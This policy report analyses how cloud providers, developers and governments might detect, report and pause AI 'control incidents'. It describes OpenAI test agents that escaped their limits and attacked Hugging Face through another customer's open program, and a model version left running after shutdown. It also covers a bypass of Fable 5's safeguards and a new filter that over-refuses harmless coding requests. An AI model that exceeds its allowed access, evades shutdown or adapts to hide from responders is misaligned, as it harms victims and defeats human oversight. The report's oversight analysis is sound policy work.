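This would help if a provider had to withdraw a popular model at short notice. A hospital that relies on the model needs to know within minutes whether to switch to another system, but can wait for an explanation of the agent's behaviour. The guidance advises providers to acknowledge a problem quickly but sets no time limit.

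CISA and its partners recommend openness about outages that nobody caused on purpose, but more caution during an attack, because an intruder who reads the details may change tactics. This advice is harder to apply to a control incident while agents are still active, because the incident has features of both. No person intends the attack, but an agent with internet access might read a status page and adapt. A provider can reduce this risk by phoning the developer and the affected customers first and keeping technical details off its public status page until the agents are contained.

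### Should providers report to the government?

Banks have to verify who their customers are and report suspicious activity. In 2023 Egan and Heim proposed similar "know-your-customer" rules for companies that rent out computing power. Microsoft had already called for something of the kind, but their paper worked out how it might operate:

1. The government sets a threshold for the total number of calculations a customer can buy before the rules apply. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount needed to train GPT-4, then among the most capable models.
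2. The provider converts the chip-hours on its bills into calculations and watches for customers approaching the threshold.
3. It checks the identity of those customers and their owners, asks for a general description of the project and keeps records.
4. It reports customers who match a high-risk profile. One possible warning sign is a request for far more computing power than leading models normally need.
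5. The government can require it to refuse or cut off certain customers.

The provider would not have to read anyone's code or data. Egan and Heim also prefer controlling rented chips to controlling sold ones, because a provider can withdraw access at any time but nobody can recall a chip that has left the country.

Banking shows two ways that reporting by cloud providers could fail. US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Bank customers also learned to split large payments into smaller ones to stay below the reporting limit, and a developer could similarly split a training run among several providers. The providers would then have to share information to detect it, which US competition law may restrict.

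The scheme deals mainly with training, so it would rarely detect an incident. OpenAI's July test would have looked like any other large job from a well-known customer. One footnote comes close to the events of 2026. In it, Egan and Heim imagine an AI model that tries to obtain more computing power for itself, and they suggest that providers check that every customer is a real legal entity. That check would not have stopped the July agents, because they never became Modal's customers and instead used a program that an existing customer had left open.

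Policy has since moved towards controlling foreign access. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs. A separate rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It controls exports of advanced chips for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres must do "robust due diligence" on their customers and their customers' owners.

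The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, at one data centre or a linked group. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that data centres already serving such customers above this level have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

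The rule shares the know-your-customer idea that a provider should know who is using its chips, but it is meant to keep computing power from certain companies. It does not target a US developer that loses control of an agent in its own data centre.

### The case for and against a larger role

A cloud provider can act when the developer is asleep and may notice the same odd pattern in several customers' accounts, which are good reasons to involve it more. But the information it can collect without invading privacy, such as chip-hours and account names, reveals very little about whether an agent has broken its limits. To find that out, the provider would have to read prompts or inspect running programs. Customers with trade secrets or medical records would object, and some would move to a provider that promises not to inspect their data.

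A cloud provider that monitored its customers for control incidents would wrongly flag some of them. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100,000 customers run AI agents and ten of them have a control incident in a given month. A monitor that catches all ten but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others will flag about 100 innocent customers as well. If the provider suspends everyone flagged, about ten in every eleven suspensions will be wrong, and some may interrupt a payment system or access to a hospital's records. Serious incidents are rare enough that a real monitor would have to be extremely accurate to avoid this problem.

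Such mistakes do more harm when a few companies dominate the market. Egan and Heim name Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle as the best-resourced providers, and count it as an advantage that the rules would affect so few companies. But one company's bad decision could stop work at thousands of businesses. Some of these providers also develop their own AI models, so they might have to decide whether to switch off a competitor. They might also hesitate to switch off their largest customer.

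These objections are strongest against a provider that monitors content and suspends accounts on its own judgement, and weaker against smaller duties. A provider could keep a phone line staffed at night for developers and victims, preserve its logs when either asks, and pass an urgent message to a customer without revealing the customer's name. It could also agree with each developer beforehand on the signs that justify cutting outbound traffic. Dubach similarly suggests that each company involved should keep logs that allow the others to reconstruct events. In July, a host that answered such a call could have contacted the owner of the open program and saved a copy of the container.

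None of this helps when someone runs an open-weight model on their own machines, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 for its investigation. There is no cloud account to suspend, and the developer cannot shut down a copy that someone else has downloaded. Egan and Heim consider extending their rules to companies that own large computing systems, but a small private server would fall far below any threshold they discuss. Responders would have to find the owner or work through the outside services that the agent uses. OpenAI's agents relied on several, including a storage account, public text-sharing sites and a service that takes screenshots of web pages. Each of the companies running these services could have blocked part of the activity.

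## Who has the authority to pause a model?

The company that trained a model normally decides whether to pause it, though a cloud provider can suspend a customer's account. Pausing can mean anything from ending one test run to withdrawing a product from millions of users, and different people make these decisions.

| What stops | Example from 2026 | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| One process or test run | OpenAI ended its active ExploitGym runs in July | At OpenAI, staff who receive an urgent alert |
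| A test programme | Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests in July | At OpenAI, the safety, security and research teams on call; not publicly clear at Anthropic |
| A training run | Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model | Senior leaders |
| Internal use of a model | OpenAI stopped all use of the main model from the Hugging Face attack | Senior leaders, though OpenAI was still settling the exact rights in August |
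| Public access | Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, after a government order | Senior leaders, and some governments |

The companies' published safety frameworks deal mainly with the larger decisions. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from several departments judges whether a model's safeguards are adequate and advises the company's leadership. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave decisions on training and release to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, which leaves more to its leaders' judgement. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on internal governance bodies and names no individual.

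These arrangements suit a release decision that takes weeks, but they don't settle who may stop a training run on a Sunday when the chief executive can't be reached. OpenAI appears to be the only one of the three to have published a rule for decisions that must be made within an hour.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Under OpenAI's new rule, people decide whether to pause work, except when nobody answers a page. The security news site CyberScoop overstated this when it reported that unresolved problems would "automatically pause the work". The rule allows 30 minutes to notify staff and another 30 for them to check the alert. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" that the alert is false. For the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, the staff on call may also end the experiments involved.

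The requirement for a conclusive answer is the most useful part because it changes what staff have to prove. Under it, the on-call staff would have had to pause the test on 27 June, however harmless the activity seemed, because the alert was clearly not a false alarm.

The rule covers research and internal use. OpenAI's report does not extend it to products that the public uses.

### Should a person or a program decide?

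Speed is a reason to give a program the authority to pause a model. Software can end a run within seconds of an alert. OpenAI's rule allows an hour, and at its average pace the intruder at Hugging Face could take more than 160 actions in that time.

False alarms are a reason to have a person decide whether to pause a model, rather than stopping it automatically, but how strong a reason depends on what the pause would interrupt. A pause is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is real, multiplied by the harm of carrying on, exceeds the cost of pausing. Suppose a break-in would cost its victims $5 million. If pausing an internal test would waste $50,000 of computing time, the developer should pause whenever the chance of a real break-in is above 1%. If pausing a public model would cost its users $2 million, the chance would have to be above 40%. An automatic stop therefore makes sense for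 an internal security test, but much less sense for a model that hospitals use.

An automatic switch can also cause harm if the wrong person controls it. An attacker who learned how to trigger one could shut down a service by faking the warning signs, and an agent with administrator rights might be able to turn the switch off. *Washington Examiner's An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that a compulsory switch would bring about the disaster it is meant to prevent, though that seems exaggerated.

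A developer has options between full service and none. When Anthropic's safety filters block a request to Fable 5, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. A developer could do the same for a whole product, using software to immediately move users to an older model that doesn't have the fault while people decide whether to withdraw the new one.

### What governments can order

The European Union has the clearest written power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under Article 93, it may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The usual route has several steps:

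1. The Commission's AI Office asks the provider for information, or receives an alert from a panel of independent scientists.
2. The office may evaluate the model itself, and can demand access to it.
3. It may open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.
4. The provider gets a chance to respond, normally at least ten working days, though the Commission can shorten this in an urgent case.
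5. The Commission makes its request. A provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can request a restriction without completing every step first, so it could probably act within days in an emergency. A case that includes an evaluation would more likely take months. The Commission does not seem to have used this power on a model yet.

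The Commission's power is also limited in incidents like the one in July because it concerns models on the EU market. OpenAI never meant to release the research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and the Commission would have had a much weaker basis for stopping an internal test in the United States than for withdrawing a product in Europe.

US states have less authority to pause a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, are transparency laws enforced through penalties, and neither lets an official order a model offline. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. An attorney general could ask a court for an injunction under some other law, but would first need enough evidence to persuade a judge.

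The UK appears to have no law allowing a minister to shut down a general-purpose model because it is dangerous. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers and cannot order them to change anything. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask a court to block an online service, but only for breaches of the Online Safety Act, which deals mostly with harmful content.

Members of Congress Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in the week that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). In his office's *AI models are escaping their cages* (2026), Lieu points out that the same acts would be a felony if a human committed them. Congress had not passed the bill by early December, but the US government had already used an export law to take a leading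 model offline in June.

### The Fable 5 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one.

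At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any other country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Bloomberg, carried by NewsTimes, 2026). It also threatened prosecution, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

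Anthropic cut off all users, although Lutnick had not ordered it to switch the models off. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a note by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time allowed for compliance at roughly 90 minutes. Both models were unavailable within hours, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

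#### The legal basis

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never this broadly.

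According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick cited a regulation on exports for military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China (15 CFR 744.22), and a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security (50 USC 4817). Lutnick said he was worried that military intelligence services in such countries might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But the order covered every foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic.

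It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. A user sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review notes that the department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Rozenshtein adds that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

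The government could argue that asking a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers might amount to obtaining the technology, if a foreign company did it. It could also argue that some individual answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible on its face, while the *Harvard Law Review* essay calls it "novel and uncertain". The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the government withdrew the controls a week later.

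The Commerce Department also followed little formal procedure. On 18 June, members of Congress asked whether it had carried out the interagency review and public notice that the law requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that this type of letter from the department did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

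#### Was the danger real?

David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and exposed only minor, known flaws. It later reported that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

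Anthropic's test results are public and are the more specific evidence, though they come from the company with the most to gain. Kessler said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, but the public has only that assurance, and Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the concern.

#### How it ended

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Many reports, including one by Tom's Hardware, give a figure of 18 days, which covers the period from the order to the end of the controls, but users were without Fable 5 for nearly 19 days.

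*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and quick notice of serious bypasses. The technical fix was modest, but the government gained a lasting role in Anthropic's releases without a new law.

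The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the administration's voluntary process for sharing models before release.

The case shows that a government can remove a model from public use in an evening, but not that an export order would stop a control incident. Such an order governs who may have access to a model, and US citizens at Anthropic could lawfully have kept running Fable 5 throughout. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test inside OpenAI, and a ban on foreign users would not have stopped the attack.

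### How the power to ground aircraft works

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a June essay that AI regulation should follow the model of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States and can ground them. The FAA used its grounding power on 6 January 2024, the day after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight.

| | Boeing 737-9, 2024 | Fable 5, 2026 |
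|---|---|---|
| Reason | A panel had blown out in flight | A report of a way around the safeguards |
| Form of the order | Public emergency directive | Private letter |
| Who had to obey | All US operators of 737-9s with that type of panel, about 171 aircraft | One company |
| Condition for return | An inspection by a method the FAA approved | A licence, or "further notice" |
| Return to service | From 26 January, 20 days after the order | 1 July, 19 days after the order |

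Both orders took effect within hours and lasted about equally long, but the rules around them differed. The FAA issues such a directive when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design. Airlines therefore knew the reason from the start. Once the FAA approved an inspection method on 24 January, they also knew exactly what they had to do, while Anthropic had to find that out by negotiating.

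Even a regulator with good powers may be slow to use them. When a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, China grounded the type the next day and European regulators did so the day after that. The FAA waited until 13 March. It then kept the aircraft out of service for 20 months because Boeing had to change the faulty software and design.

That longer case may be the better guide to AI. An inspector can check whether a panel's bolts are in place, but a developer may need thousands of test runs to learn whether a model still misbehaves. The FAA also knows which airline flies each aircraft, whereas OpenAI found a forgotten version of its model running days after it thought it had stopped every version. A similar power over AI would need a reliable register of models in place before an incident and an agreed test for letting a model return to use.

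### Amodei's proposal to block risky training

In June, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block the release of a dangerous model. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and "pacing the frontier". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the government could block training as well as releases. Developers would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

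Extending the power to training would close part of the gap in the European law, since a model can do harm before anyone releases it. The waiting period would also give a developer time to find faults before they pass into the next model. The waiting period alone would not stop an incident in progress. An official would also need to learn of the incident quickly and have the authority to issue an order before completing a full review.

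Amodei does not want a general pause, which the essay calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic has begun to apply some of the ideas to itself. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, and Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that the company already observes a 14-day version of the wait. These steps are evidence that a leading company can withstand short delays, but they are little evidence of whether a rival with less money could withstand a delay of three months.

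Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors. The argument is that audits and assessments favor large companies because they are fixed costs. A company with one family of models can spread them over billions of dollars in sales, while a small firm that adapts many models for business customers would pay them repeatedly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised the opposite objection to Amodei's September essay, asking why the industry should police itself at all when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

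Cost is a strong objection to requiring audits and resident evaluators for every developer. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by exempting developers that use less than a certain amount of computing power, though VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that anyone can download and alter. Cost is a weaker objection to an emergency power to block a particular training run, because that power costs a small company nothing unless the government uses it.

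Officials could also use the power to pause a model to favour some companies over others. In the Fable 5 case, the report that prompted the order came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents computers to it but also develops its own models. The order applied only to Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its blacklisting. Nothing proves that Amazon's interests or the court case influenced the decision, but outsiders had no way to check, because the order came in a private letter and there was no published standard. Amodei's June essay asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Requiring officials to publish their reasons for an order, and allowing a quick appeal to a court, would provide some protection.

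Congress may take up the question soon. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January 2027, have joined calls for a law on AI risks. President Trump has dismissed such calls and could veto a bill.

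## What deadlines do cybersecurity rules set, and how well do they work?

An official who has the power to pause a model can't act on an incident without hearing about it. Cybersecurity regulators have faced this problem longer than AI regulators, and their rules now give companies between one hour and several days to report incidents.

The table compares eight of the main rules. NIS2 is the EU's general cybersecurity directive, DORA is its regulation for financial firms, and the GDPR is its data protection law. CIRCIA is a 2022 US law on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. The SEC regulates companies whose shares trade on US markets.

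| Rule | Who reports to whom | What starts the clock | First report due | Later reports | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Larger companies in important sectors, to a national cyber team or authority | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours | Fuller notice at 72 hours, final report a month after that notice | For the most important companies, national maximums of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
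| DORA | Financial firms, to their national supervisor | Classification as "major", with a backstop based on awareness | 4 hours after classification, at most 24 hours after awareness | 72 hours after the first report, then a final report within a month | Set by each country |
| GDPR | Organisations responsible for personal data, to a data protection authority | Awareness of a breach | 72 hours | Further details in stages | Up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
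| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Critical infrastructure companies, to CISA | Reasonable belief that an incident occurred, or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a payment | Prompt updates on important new facts | Subpoena, then court action |
| SEC | Listed companies, to the public | Finding that the incident is material, meaning important to investors | 4 business days | Amendment when missing facts emerge | SEC enforcement |
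| US banking regulators | Banks, to their federal regulator | Finding that a serious incident occurred | 36 hours | None required | Ordinary bank supervision |
| India | Companies, data centres and public bodies, to the national cyber team | Noticing the incident or hearing of it | 6 hours | Further details within a reasonable time | Up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 10 million rupees, or both |
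| China (since November 2025) | Network operators, to the authorities for their sector or province | Discovery of an incident of at least "relatively major" rank | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 2 for central government bodies, 4 for most others | Review within 30 days of the end of the response | Set by other laws, heavier if late or false reports cause serious harm |

CIRCIA's deadlines do not yet bind anyone. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), CISA sent its final rule to the White House on 1 October, and the review was still pending on 10 November. The rule does not appear to have come out by early December, more than a year after Congress's deadline. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, though others may do so voluntarily. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule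 Changes Ahead* (2026) notes that the statute itself sets the 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines. The final rule can still change which companies must report and which incidents count.

NIS2 has also been in use for less time than its date suggests. EU countries had until October 2024 to write it into national law, and in May 2025 the European Commission was still warning 19 of the 27 that they had not fully done so.

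### When the clock starts

Suppose a listed US bank notices strange logins at 9 am on a Monday. After investigating, it concludes at 3 pm on Wednesday that the incident is serious enough to report.

- Under a 24-hour clock that starts at awareness, the report is due at 9 am on Tuesday, before the bank knows whether the incident is serious.
- Under the US banking rule, which allows 36 hours from the finding, it is due at 3 am on Friday.
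- Under the SEC rule, which allows four business days from the finding, it is due the following Tuesday.

If the bank took two more weeks to reach its conclusion, the first deadline would not change, but the other two would fall two weeks later. The SEC tries to prevent such delays by requiring companies to judge materiality "without unreasonable delay", but that phrase is very open to interpretation.

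DORA combines both clocks. A financial firm must report within four hours of classifying an incident as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. If it classifies the incident after those 24 hours have passed, it has four hours from then, so a European bank with the same timetable would have to report by 7 pm on Wednesday. The 24-hour limit pushes firms to classify quickly but does not force them to report while they are still unsure.

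China's rules reduce the uncertainty by setting numerical thresholds. For instance, a leak of personal data on at least a million people counts as a relatively major incident. Staff can apply a threshold like that at night without a lawyer, although in the first hour they may not know how many people's data leaked.

When a reporting deadline starts at awareness, it matters whose awareness counts. In December 2018, an outside researcher told Twitter about a bug that had made some users' private tweets public. Lawyers at the US parent company recognised a possible data breach on 3 January 2019. Staff then left the data protection officer off the incident ticket, so the Irish subsidiary that was legally responsible for European users did not learn of the bug until 7 January. It reported the bug the next day.

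Ireland's Data Protection Commission decided that the subsidiary should have known by 3 January at the latest. That made the report two days late, and the commission fined the company €450,000. The commission based its decision on when Twitter would have known if its own procedure had worked. By the same reasoning, a developer whose on-call staff failed to tell its incident leaders about an incident could not easily claim to have been unaware of it.

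Regulators also allow some time to investigate a suspected breach. Official guidance on the GDPR treats an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has affected personal data, and CIRCIA's "reasonable belief" standard is similar. A single odd login would not start the reporting period under either law. However, a company could keep investigating to avoid becoming certain.

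### An early warning or a single report

NIS2 is the clearest example of reporting in stages. The early warning, due within 24 hours, has to indicate only whether the company suspects a malicious or unlawful act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The notice due within 72 hours adds a first assessment of severity and any technical traces of the attack. The final report covers the likely cause and the company's remedies.

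The SEC rule centers on a single report, which the company files after it has established the main facts. The report must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. The company may leave out technical details that would hamper its response, and the attorney general can delay publication to protect national security or public safety.

These designs suit different readers. A cyber agency can use an incomplete warning to look for the same attack elsewhere, while treating the first account as provisional. Investors may sell their shares in response to one. Intruders can also read a public filing, which is another reason to delay it.

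Criminals have tried to exploit the SEC's rule. In November 2023, before the rule had taken effect, a ransomware group complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had not disclosed the group's attack. Five banking associations asked the SEC in May 2025 to repeal the requirement, partly because it gives extortionists leverage, and the dispute continued into 2026, when a financial industry coalition appealed to the SEC (Weldon 2026, *Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*).

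The main objection to early warnings is that they take responders away from handling the incident. How much time they take depends largely on what the warning has to contain. US banks can give their 36-hour notice by phone or email, with no prescribed form and no required follow-up. The call takes a few minutes, though the regulator may never receive a written account of the cause.

An early warning is also more useful if the recipient responds. NIS2 requires the national authority to give initial feedback within 24 hours where possible, and to offer guidance if the company asks. Most of the other rules in the table put duties only on the company.

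Staged reporting is therefore better for incidents that are still spreading, while a single later report works for informing a market or keeping a record.

### Do companies comply, and can agencies use the reports?

Some companies report late. Booking.com learned on 13 January 2019 that criminals had obtained customers' data through hotel staff, but didn't tell the Dutch data protection authority until 7 February, 22 days after the deadline. The authority fined it €475,000. Nobody can calculate a reliable compliance rate, because regulators can count late reports but not the incidents that companies never noticed or never reported.

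Other reports arrive on time but contain little. In the first months after the SEC rule took effect, several companies filed under the heading for material incidents while stating that they had found no material effect. They probably filed early out of caution, but investors could no longer tell from the heading which incidents mattered. In May 2024, the head of the SEC division that oversees corporate disclosures asked companies to use a different heading unless they had found the incident material.

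The US power sector has the opposite problem. According to *CIRCIA Harmonization*, an article by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, power companies filed 16 reports in the first four years of the grid's current reporting standard, and none described an event that met the standard's definition of a "Reportable" incident. The 16 were presumably attempted attacks, which the standard also covers. Either the grid's most important systems had no serious incidents in those years, or the definition is so narrow that it misses events an agency would want to know about. An earlier gap between what utilities told the Department of Energy and what they told the grid's standards body suggests that the definition is partly to blame.

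#### Too many reports for too few people

CISA may soon receive far more incident reports. In its 2024 proposal, the agency estimated that CIRCIA would cover about 316,000 organisations and produce about 210,000 reports by 2033. Industry commenters feared that the proposed definition would flood the agency with reports of minor incidents, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The commenters have an interest in a narrower rule, but in one of CISA's simulated attacks, a government organisation did miss the real alarms among thousands of others.

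The agency is also short of staff, though in September 2026 it was about to fill hundreds of critical vacancies (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). New employees will help, but they may still be learning the work when the first mandatory reports arrive.

CISA's new reporting form, released on 9 November, could make the reports easier to use. It asks victims to describe what they saw using terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Mascellino reports that CISA expects better data to help it link incidents that would otherwise look separate. The change is sensible because reports that describe the same method in different words are hard to match. However, CISA has had the form for less than a month.

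#### Evidence of effects

The best-known evidence that notification reduces harm concerns notices to the people affected. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used differences in when US states adopted breach notification laws to measure the laws' effect. Using data from 2002 to 2009, they estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6% on average.

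The effect is modest. It could come from people watching their accounts after they receive a notice, from companies protecting their data better to avoid having to send one, or from both. The estimate relies on victims' complaints to a federal agency, so it misses victims who never complained.

The study cannot show whether reporting an incident to a cyber agency within 24 hours prevents more harm than reporting it within 72. Researchers would need to compare similar incidents under different deadlines and know what the agency did with each report, which agencies rarely publish. The specific deadlines in these laws therefore seem to be based more on judgements about what is practical than on evidence of what works.

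### Reporting the same incident several times

In July 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations from 37 agencies. Of these, 48 require companies to report incidents, including 15 in financial services, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026).

GAO calls the 48 reporting requirements "potentially" duplicative because each applies only to certain firms, and no company has to file all 48 reports. But some firms do face overlapping requirements. At a GAO panel on 16 July, financial representatives described reporting a single incident within 72 hours to the credit union regulator, within 24 to 72 hours under the proposed CIRCIA rule, and within four business days to the SEC. Each of the three has its own definition of a reportable incident.

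Geller (2026), in *GAO report spotlights industry’s concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations*, reports the panel's complaint that such rules made their jobs much harder. The panel is weak evidence of how much harder, because it had six members, all from organisations that had already commented on the rules. In GAO's summary, "most" can mean four people. Participants in earlier panels said that duplicate reports took time away from the response, which is plausible, but GAO gives no figure for the hours lost.

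The government has been slow to harmonise these rules. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security recommended that they share definitions, deadlines and the events that start the clock. As of May 2026, according to GAO, the department had not reported on the outcome, and a forum where regulators had discussed harmonisation had been inactive since late 2024. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has said that "a lot of attention" went into fitting CIRCIA to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The rule has not yet been issued, so companies cannot yet judge how well it fits.

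Power companies can already file the report required by the grid standard on the form they use for the Department of Energy. CISA has said it will explore letting financial firms satisfy two sets of rules with one report.

Healey and Pearl (2026), in *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, argue that the problem matters less than it used to because AI can do much of the duplicate paperwork. They are probably right about copying the same facts into several forms. But a model cannot remove a real conflict between two rules, and someone still has to decide when each deadline began to run.

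#### The EU's plan for one entry point

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single website for incident reports under NIS2, DORA, the GDPR and several other laws. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would run it, as the law firm Alston & Bird explains. A company would submit its information once and the website would pass it to the right national authorities, which Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* sums up as "report once, share many".

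The portal would appeal to a bank that has lost customers' data and must tell both its financial supervisor and the data protection authority. *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), from the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, supports the plan and calls for it to cover the EU's AI Act as well. It also rightly warns that "simplification cannot stop at the portal". Under the proposal, NIS2 would keep its existing starting events and deadlines, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. The Commission did propose a longer GDPR window of 96 hours, for high-risk breaches only, but deadlines would still differ between the laws.

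Agence Europe's *Trade secrets rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reports that several governments objected that the system would be complex and could endanger information systems and national security. A central store of fresh incident reports would be a valuable target, because some of them would describe weaknesses that companies had not yet fixed. It could also fail when everyone needed it. The Commission answered, in slides reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), that the website was technically possible and could have suitable safeguards.

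CENTR, which represents Europe's national internet domain registries, doubts that many companies would benefit from an EU-wide website. EU rules mostly tie a company to the country where it is established, so it typically already reports to just one country. This weakens the case for an EU-wide website but not for a single website within each country, since the bank in the example has to report to two authorities in the same capital.

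The governments have moved towards that second option. In March 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden circulated a *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026), which would limit ENISA to running an information site and send all reports directly to member states. On 21 October, the member states agreed a joint position, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), this position replaces the EU website with one entry point in each country, plus an EU information point. Companies still have to use the existing channels, because negotiations will begin only once the European Parliament has its own position.

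National entry points would remove much of the duplication at less risk. They would help less if an AI agent broke into companies in five countries in one night, because each country's authority would have only its own report until somebody compared all five.

### What carries over to AI incidents

These rules mainly bind the organisation whose systems or data are harmed. In a control incident, the developer is the source of the harm and may not have suffered any damage that counts under the rules.

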